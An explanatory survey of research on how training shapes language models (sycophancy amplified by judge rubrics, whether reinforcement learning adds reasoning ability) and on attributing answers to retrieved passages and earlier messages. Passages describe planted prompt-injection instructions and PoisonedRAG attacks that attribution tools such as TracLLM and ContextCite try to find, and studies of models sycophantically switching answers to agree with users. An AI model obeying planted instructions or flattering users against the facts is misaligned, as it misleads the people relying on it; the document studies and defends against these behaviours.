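The audit doesn't show what a model would learn from these ratings, because the researchers didn't train one on them. They did train a model on ratings from an AI judge. They chose 20 admirable values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the judge a grading guide for each. They didn't mention agreement in the prompt for these guides, but the one for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

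Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with grading guides that promoted a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the gap varied. Training can therefore amplify a preference that nobody intended to put into the guide, although the effect in this experiment was small.

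### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether each answer is right, so the model can't earn reward by flattering a judge. This training often raises mathematics and coding scores substantially. Researchers still disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k.

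For a single problem, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance per attempt therefore has a $1-0.95^{64}\approx 96\%$ chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

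$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For example, with one correct attempt out of 16, pass@4 is 25%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning adds reliability rather than ability. Models trained this way outperform their base models when each has one attempt, but with many attempts the base models tend to catch up and often overtake them. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, can introduce new patterns of reasoning.

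Training can make a model more likely, on average, to solve problems in one attempt but less likely to solve them within 64. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model has a 5% chance of solving each one per attempt. If training raises that chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

The training method helps to explain this pattern. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and a program gives each attempt a score $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

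$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, their advantage is about 1.73, and that of the wrong ones is about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the score. With a 5% chance per attempt, this happens about two-thirds of the time. With a chance of one in a million, it happens almost every time. The method therefore needs the model to succeed occasionally before it can make success more common. (A right answer can also come from bad reasoning, and Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use influence scores to filter out unhelpful attempts.)

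Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the training still helps someone who asks a question only once. It might, for example, raise the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 80%. The base model's 64 attempts are much less useful, because someone would still have to work out which was right.

### Why many attempts are an imperfect test of ability

A model given enough attempts can reach correct answers by guessing, which can be mistaken for ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Picking one of those values at random on each try would produce the right answer within 64 tries about 89% of the time. The base model in the paper's experiment solved every problem, but it took 8,192 attempts.

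Blind guessing can succeed even on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. Guessing is less of a problem for long programs or proofs, because random attempts would almost never pass a check.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts about 77% of the time. If the trained model then solves it, the problem looks newly solvable even though the base model always had a small chance. A language model typically gives some probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any solution. Saying that a base model could already solve a problem therefore means little unless we give the number of attempts.

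One way to reduce the effect of guessing is to use fewer attempts, though this also misses rare successes. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32. Xumeng Wen and others count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, which requires judging the reasoning.

Dragoi and colleagues instead ask how many problems a model solves at a chosen level of reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a proportion $\tau$ of attempts succeed. If we write that share as $G(\tau)$, then

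$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all success-rate thresholds τ, and a large $k$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest thresholds. At $k=64$, about 96% of the weight is on thresholds below 5%.

Researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on unfamiliar variants of five kinds of mathematics problem, before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Training increased the share of problems that the model solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%, and the share it solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%. So the gain included some problems that the model had previously solved less than 20% of the time. But these shares, called Cover@τ, don't show whether a problem that rose above 20% had started at 10% or at zero.

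### Borrowing words from the trained model

Researchers can also find out what training added by combining the base and trained models within a single answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy they had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. They sampled 16 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training had raised the average score from 10.00% to 19.32%.

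Training had also changed the model's style. The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, while the base model began in many different ways and rarely wrote "Wait". The experiment tested which of the differences between the models mattered.

Zhang and colleagues used power sampling to test whether training had only exaggerated the base model's existing preferences. Power sampling makes a model's more probable answers even more probable, without any training. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, it added 2 to 4 points for three base models. On the AIME problems, it did no better overall than taking the most probable token each time. It also left more of the long AIME answers unfinished, so a better version might help more.

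The main test was token replacement. At every step, both models read the text so far and each ranked the possible next tokens. If their top choices differed, the program used the trained model's choice. If they agreed, it sampled the token from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the average score rose to 18.44%. That recovers

$$\frac{18.44-10.00}{19.32-10.00}\approx 90.5\%$$

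of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

Every answer produced by token replacement began with "Alright". A separate test was designed to isolate the effect of that word by making the base model start with it and then continue alone.

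| What produced the answer | Average score | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.44% | 43.33% |
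| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The single word recovered 35% of the gain, perhaps because it had often preceded careful working in the pretraining data. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and adding "I" to the opening removed half the improvement.

The later replacements mattered more, raising the score 5.2 points above what replacing "Alright" alone achieved. Some of that gain could have come from avoiding unlikely tokens at difficult moments, whichever model chose the alternative. But using the base model's top choice at those moments added only 1.5 points, so most of the gain depended on the trained model's choices.

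The trained model's word choices didn't follow a simple rule. The researchers examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were pauses and openings such as "Wait" and "Alright". In one answer, the trained model supplied "Wait" just after the text reached a total of 809, and the continuation checked for double counting. Yet when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell to 4.48%, because the fixed rules couldn't identify where there was something to check and an interruption would help.

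The experiment shows that training changed the model's preferred token in relatively few places, and that these changes account for most of its gain. It doesn't show that the changes were minor, or that the base model would have found the right ones without help. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the combined answers, but that figure isn't its share of the credit. Each token taken from the trained model affected everything that followed, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The trained model also had some control over the other 96%, since the base model wrote only where the two models' top choices agreed. The trained model would probably have written most of those tokens anyway.

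When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Token replacement solved 67.5%. To check whether any mixture of the models would do as well, Zhang and colleagues used the trained model for 92% of whole answers and the base model for the rest. This gave the same average score as token replacement but solved only 61.5% at 256 attempts. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, because token replacement combined them with the base model's greater variety. Token replacement's advantage over the base model could be due to chance, since the confidence interval includes zero, and the method needs more computing per attempt because both models must run.

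### Problems that become solvable after training

If reinforcement learning adds only reliability, the base model should already have some success on the problems that the trained model newly solves. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model solved but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

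Before this training, the model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average, and it solved 78% of them when given eight attempts. The result is good evidence of improved reliability on school arithmetic, but little evidence about whether training could help with problems the model almost never solves.

Du and colleagues also looked inside a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 13 points during training. This model isn't a base model, because it had already been through other post-training. The features that training strengthened were mostly about layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker.

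The researchers then strengthened the layout features in the untrained model. Its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% it reached after short training. This score counted an answer only if the model put it inside the required markers. When the grading ignored the markers, the improvement was much smaller. Much of the early gain therefore came from the model putting answers where the grading program could find them, and the model could already work out many of those answers before training.

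Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers, regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Judging by these percentages, the test may have had only about 120 questions, so the gain could be 13 more correct answers. Du and colleagues call the gain a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning.

Whether a trained model keeps its lead over many attempts also seems to depend on the subject. *INFUSER* (2026), which uses influence scores to guide a model's self-training, reports that its trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base stayed ahead of the original on four mathematics benchmarks at every number of attempts up to 128. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the original caught up after four attempts.

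In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the right training can give models new capacity. They wanted to fix the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They chose 20 of these, half of them just beyond its ability, and fine-tuned the model on solutions written by a teacher model. They then continued reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

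Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training, they solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350 because the models also failed 38 that they had previously solved.

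The average for ordinary reinforcement learning combines very different results. The training lowered pass@256 by about 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it by about 14 for Qwen3-8B, where it also beat the curriculum method on two of the three benchmarks. So ordinary reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts, but it doesn't do so reliably.

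The curriculum results are less clear evidence of new ability. The new ideas may have come from the teacher's solutions, which would fit Yue and colleagues' view of distillation. The main comparison doesn't include models that received those solutions without reinforcement learning.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Before training, Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B-Base solved 76.0%. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, prompts or length limits. But if the set-up prevented the model from finishing its answers or presenting them correctly, it already had some of the "new" capacity before training. Cai and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent with each other. The pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count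 is 86.

### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all the reinforcement learning experiments above used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly short training runs on mathematics. Their results may not carry over to the leading commercial models, and it is hard to predict whether reinforcement learning would add more or less to those models. A stronger base model will occasionally solve harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on, but it will also already solve many of the problems that training teaches a small model. Longer training may matter too, as it did for Du and colleagues. Both they and Zhang and colleagues cite Mingjie Liu and others, who argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to solve.

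Long tasks also make it hard to tell greater reliability from new ability. If a programming task requires 100 correct decisions in a row, with no chance to recover from a mistake, a model that gets each decision right 80% of the time will finish about once in five billion attempts. If training raises that rate to 98%, the model will finish about 13% of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at decisions it could already make, but no practical number of attempts before training would have shown that it could complete the task.

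Real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, so the numbers wouldn't be this extreme. Still, a result about short mathematics problems, which a small model can solve by luck in 64 attempts, may be weak evidence about work that takes hours. To test this on a frontier model, researchers would need its base model and training snapshots, which developers of closed models generally don't release.

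## Tracing an answer to retrieved documents and earlier messages

Researchers can remove a passage from a prompt without retraining the model, so they can often measure the effect of context instead of estimating it. The difficulties are choosing what to remove and deciding what counts as a different answer.

### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. Researchers keep the model's original answer, delete one passage from the prompt, and calculate how probable that answer has become. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of passage $s_i$ as

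$$\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the context.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot how long they have to claim a refund, and it answers "30 days". Its prompt contains three passages: the refund policy, instructions for the claim form, and the baggage rules. With invented figures, and plain probabilities instead of logarithms, the results might be:

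| Prompt | Probability of "30 days" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All three passages | 0.90 | |
| Without the refund policy | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Without the form instructions | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without the baggage rules | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The refund policy is clearly the source. Now suppose the form instructions also give the 30-day limit. If we delete either passage, the limit is still in the other, and the probability stays at 0.90. All three passages then score zero, so the scores don't distinguish the two that supply the answer from the irrelevant baggage rules.

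An answer is overdetermined when several passages in the prompt could each produce it, just as when 50 training documents taught the same fact. This can hide an attack. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt in which one passage gives the release date of a television series and another contains a planted instruction to output that date. Deleting the planted instruction has almost no effect because the other passage still gives the date, so an investigator relying on this test would miss the instruction.

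Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, a model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Deleting either one prevents that conclusion, so each passage gets full credit and the scores add up to twice the real effect.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both problems. Start with no passages, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much each raises the probability of the answer when it arrives. A passage's score is its average contribution over all possible orders. For $n$ passages there are $n!$ possible orders, so the score of passage $i$ is

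$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(B_{\pi})\big].$$

The sum runs over every order $\pi$, and $B_{\pi}$ is the group of passages that come before passage $i$ in that order. The value $v$ of a group is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only that group. Wang and colleagues give an equivalent formula that sums over groups instead of orders.

In the airline example, whichever of the two useful passages comes first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.40. The baggage rules score zero. The scores add up to 0.80, the whole effect of the context. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists this matching total among the properties that make the method fair, along with equal credit for equal contributors and no credit for documents that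 add nothing.

However, a Shapley value doesn't show how the passages work together. Here are the scores when either passage is enough and when the model needs both:

| | Either passage is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability with only one | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.00 | 0.80 |
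| Shapley value of each | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases. They are suitable for dividing a payment between two publishers, but checking whether the model would still give the answer without an unreliable page also requires the leave-one-out scores.

An exact calculation requires the probability of the answer for every possible subset of passages, which is 8 subsets for three passages and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents, so researchers usually sample some of the orders in which passages can be added.

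### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, deletes many sentences at once and uses statistics to separate their effects:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random mask, which keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability. The researchers found that 32 masks were often enough.
3. For each mask, give the model the remaining sentences and calculate the probability $p$ of its original answer.
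4. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while log-odds have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a linear model.
5. Fit the model $\hat g(v)=b+w_1v_1+\dots+w_dv_d$ to these values, where $v_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps sentence $i$ and 0 if it deletes it.
6. Use each weight $w_i$ as that sentence's score.

In the first airline example, log-odds are about 2.2 with the refund policy and −2.2 without it, so the policy's weight is about 4.4.

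Ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as sentences. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when only a few sentences matter, which is usually the case. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that the number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

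Random masks also help with duplicates. If two passages each state the 30-day limit, about a quarter of the masks will delete both, and the answer's probability will fall. Without the LASSO penalty, each passage would get a weight of about 2.2. The linear model identifies both sources, though it overestimates the answer's probability with neither passage, predicting 0.25 when the real figure is 0.10.

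With ten copies of the fact, this no longer works. A mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of deleting all ten, so the answer would probably never fail in 32 masks, and all ten copies would score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to be less reliable when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few masks to check whether the scores predict the results under those masks.

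### Two measures of quality

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures to judge the scores. The first is the drop in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sources. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more to the answer.

The second is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests all the scores together. Researchers draw new random masks and, for each one, add up the scores of the sentences it keeps. They then rank the masks by these totals and compare that ranking with one based on the answer's actual probability under each mask. An LDS of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

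The original tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024, on two sets of questions and a set of news articles to summarise. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention weights control how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. Averaging these weights worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi.

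ContextCite also helped find malicious instructions hidden in a document. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama, and did so 90% and 85% of the time on two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi.

### Cheaper and different methods

For a prompt with 100 sentences, exact leave-one-out takes 101 runs of the model and ContextCite takes 32. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite needs 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used for every sentence in the answer.

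AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with three shortcuts. It reuses calculations for the unchanged text before the deleted passage, which halves the work in theory and made the method about 1.6 times as fast in practice. It can also delete whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. Finally, it can use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

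With these shortcuts, Liu and colleagues made the calculation more than 300 times as fast as before and 30 times as fast as writing the answer. It can be faster than writing because a model can score all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to write a new one token by token. But AttriBoT has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both may look unimportant, and AttriBoT may drop both in the first round.

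Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Instead of deleting tokens, they calculate how the answer's probability would change as the model's attention to each token weakened. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of runs is proportional to

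$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes a little more than twice as many runs, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method of the same general kind can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which limits how strongly tokens can interact. They found evidence consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, but that is a very small model, and it is too early to assume that large ones are stable too.

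TracLLM finds the few passages in a long prompt that are responsible for an answer. It divides the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until each group contains a single passage. It can use Shapley values for the scoring, but averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%, because a passage such as "Alice is taller than Bob" may matter only when a particular other passage is already in the prompt, and a full average would dilute that signal. The resulting scores no longer add up to the whole effect, so they are better for finding responsible passages than for dividing credit among them. In one test, TracLLM identified 89% of the malicious passages that an attack called PoisonedRAG had planted.

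*TokenShapley* (2025) makes exact Shapley values practical to compute by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. The predictor finds tokens in the context whose internal representations resemble that of the current token. The resulting values describe this predictor, which may not depend on the same text as the language model.

Some training can also make attention weights more reliable. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which deletes random tokens in a set of training examples and learns which attention heads (the model's many components that produce attention weights) best predict the effects. For a new answer, AT2 uses only the attention weights. It was about as accurate as deleting text anew for each answer and took several times less computation.

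### A comparison in 2026

Trinh and colleagues compared four of these methods on Llama 3 8B, which the original ContextCite tests also used, and on two newer Qwen3 models. These are their results for TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The drop is how much the log-probability fell after they deleted the highest-ranked source.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, drop | Llama 3 8B, LDS | Qwen3 8B, drop | Qwen3 8B, LDS |
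|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 50.2 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 49.8 | 0.56 |

ContextCite has the best LDS on both models, while AttriBoT has the largest drop on Qwen. Trinh and colleagues argue that the measures favour methods that resemble them. A method gets a high LDS by accurately predicting the effects of random masks, which ContextCite is trained to do. The drop is measured by deleting one source, as in leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates. It is therefore odd that AttriBoT has a smaller drop than ContextCite on Llama. Exact leave-one-out always finds the single source with the largest drop, so either AttriBoT's shortcuts missed that source or the set-ups differed.

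They therefore added a test based on whether the model answers correctly. Each cybersecurity question came with six passages. They tested the model with only the passage that a method ranked highest, and separately with only the other five. For Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top passage alone recovered 86% of the accuracy that the full context had added, but deleting it lost only 25%. For ContextCite, the figures were 57% and 7%. One passage was often enough but seldom necessary, because the other five contained much of the same information. On a combined score for both tests, TracLLM came first in seven of nine comparisons, even though it had done poorly on the LDS.

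The best method depends on the purpose. ContextCite is a good choice for predicting what will happen to the answer when someone deletes part of the context, and TracLLM is a good choice for finding a passage that would support the answer by itself.

### Looking inside the model with MIRAGE

MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, first asks which words in the answer depend on the context at all. At each position $i$ it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the retrieved documents:

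$$m_i=\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^i_{\text{ctx}}\,\|\,P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In "You have 30 days", the word "have" might score near zero and "30" much higher. One version of MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

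For each of these tokens, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would most likely have generated without the documents, perhaps "90". It then uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the difference in probability between "30" and "90" is to each token in the documents. Influence functions also use gradients, but with respect to the weights instead of the prompt. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the most influential tokens.

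Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 1,144 examples in five languages. It agreed with human judgments 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% after they tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. A model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge whether one text supports another, scored 84.2% with English translations of the examples and 68.0% without them.

These figures are weaker evidence about what caused an answer than they seem. The human annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, but couldn't observe whether the model had used it. A method that correctly identified a supporting document as unused would score lower.

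In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested MIRAGE's gradient step on its own. On the QuoteSum question set, it found the right passage for 71–72% of the selected phrases, compared with 77–80% for a method that compares internal representations. Their own method, which combines attention weights with the grammar of the sentence, did better than both. The gradient step is also slow because it needs a separate calculation for every token it explains. But human annotators had again chosen the correct passages, so the comparison mainly measures how well each method finds supporting passages.

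### When the wording changes but the claim doesn't

Leave-one-out and ContextCite usually measure the probability of the exact words in the original answer. Suppose the chatbot wrote "Claims must reach us within 30 days of the ticket's date of issue", copying a phrase from the refund policy. Without that page, the chatbot might write "You have 30 days from when the ticket was issued". The claim is the same, but the original sentence is much less likely without the page.

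Small changes in token probability compound over a sentence. If the probability of each of 12 ordinary tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the whole sentence becomes about 130 times less probable, even if the probability of "30" stays the same. The refund policy would get a high score for supplying the wording, and the page that supplied the number might look less important.

Trinh and colleagues similarly distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the effect of the knowledge it contains. This distinction may help explain the very large drops in their comparison. A fall of 64 in log-probability is far more than we'd expect from one uncertain fact, and probably comes partly from many changes in wording.

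One remedy is to score only the tokens that carry the claim, such as "30". Another is to let the model write a new answer without the passage and check whether it means the same thing, as in the example of the moon's diameter. The second method takes more computing, and a person or another model has to compare the meanings.

*MaxShapley* (2025), designed for search engines that might pay their sources, divides the answer into key points, uses a language model to judge how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from those judgments. Wording matters less, but because the method measures support, it could credit a page that the model ignored when it wrote the answer.

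Deleting text can also change the meaning of what is left. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" becomes John. A change in the answer might then come from this new, false statement about John as well as from the loss of information about Charlie. (A low score has its own ambiguity, since the model may already have known the fact from training.)

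### Rerunning a conversation

Earlier messages are part of the context, so the same methods apply to them. The simplest test is to ask the final question again in a fresh chat. If the assistant gives the same answer, the earlier messages weren't necessary for it. If the answer changes, some of them probably mattered, and deleting one message at a time can show which ones.

A new chat used to check whether an answer depended on earlier messages must not carry over information from other chats. Some chatbots keep saved memories or personal instructions across chats. A web search may return different pages, which could change the answer. The question must also make sense on its own, so "What about Texas?" may need rewriting as "What is the capital of Texas?"

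Anyone can do this without access to the model's probabilities, but a single rerun isn't enough because a chatbot's output is partly random. Ten reruns of each version might be enough to notice that an answer which nearly always appeared now hardly ever does. Reliably telling a 90% rate from an 80% rate would take about 200 reruns of each.

Deleting one message can also be misleading, because later messages often repeat what it contained. Suppose a customer writes "I think I have 90 days, and the ticket was issued on 1 March", and the assistant replies that the deadline is 30 May. Later the customer asks for the deadline again, and the assistant repeats it. If we delete only the customer's first message, the date is still in the assistant's first reply, and if we delete only that reply, the assistant can calculate the date again. Both messages therefore score close to zero, although the customer's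 mistaken belief led to the answer. To detect this, we'd have to remove the belief and have the assistant rewrite all its later replies.

The same problem can occur within one answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the first sentence to the context. It may find no source for the second, because the model could work out the age from the sentence it had just written.

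### Following a chain of messages

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such chains by repeating the attribution at each step. In its example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. An ordinary attribution method gives the highest score to the previous message, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim comes from an earlier message, in which the assistant concluded from the customer's health reason and a field in the booking record that the customer was eligible.

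Tokengeist starts from the claim and selects up to three of the most relevant earlier messages. If a message comes from the user or the operator, the trace stops there. If it comes from the assistant, Tokengeist looks for the messages it depended on. If it is a tool result, such as the output of a database search, the trace continues from the assistant's request to the tool.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 685 conversations in which assistants used tools. In the airline and retail conversations, two attention-based methods found 18% of the original sources on average when applied once, and 87% when Tokengeist applied them repeatedly. Applying them once worked well enough when an answer came directly from one message.

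This is good evidence that a single pass misses chains, but it doesn't show that Tokengeist recovers the causes of an answer. Language models made the maps of correct sources, and the researchers checked only samples of them. The airline and retail conversations came from GPT-4.1, while smaller open models did the attribution. When Tokengeist repeatedly applied a method that only compares the meaning of messages, without looking inside any model, it still found 76.5% of the sources. Success on the test therefore depends largely on where information appears in the conversation. To check that a message made a difference, someone would still have to delete it and rerun what followed.

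### Stated beliefs and leading questions

A user can supply an answer without meaning to, by asking "It's Sydney, isn't it?" instead of "What is the capital of Australia?" Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user sycophancy, but agreement alone doesn't show that the user influenced the answer. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief. The leave-one-out test applies here too, with the stated belief removed from the question. If the model still gives the same answer, its agreement isn't sycophantic.

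*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares answers in this way, letting models reply only "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Here is an invented example with 100 questions, in which the user always states a false belief:

| Answer to the neutral question | Number | After the user states a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 55 still correct, 10 wrong, 5 uncertain |
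| Uncertain | 10 | 6 still uncertain, 4 wrong |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 still wrong |

The model agreed with the user on 34 questions, but the user's belief changed only 14 of those answers. The belief also caused the model to switch from a correct answer to "uncertain" on five questions. The study tracks these switches separately because a remedy for sycophancy could reduce false agreement merely by making the model less willing to answer.

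*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) is stricter about what the model knew to begin with. It keeps only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the options, then measures the share of these on which at least one wrong opinion changes the answer. This share may be higher than the chance that a single user remark would change the answer, because only one of the opinions has to work. All three models changed their answers more often in conversations with several rounds than in a single prompt, so a test with one message may underestimate the effect in a longer chat.

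A message such as "I think you're wrong, it's Sydney" contains both disapproval and a candidate answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) varied the two separately and found that, for short factual answers, the candidate answer accounted for almost all of the influence on the model's answer. A model might therefore pick up "Sydney" from a question that expresses no opinion. Disapproval can still do harm without a candidate answer, however. The paper cites an experiment by Laban and others in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

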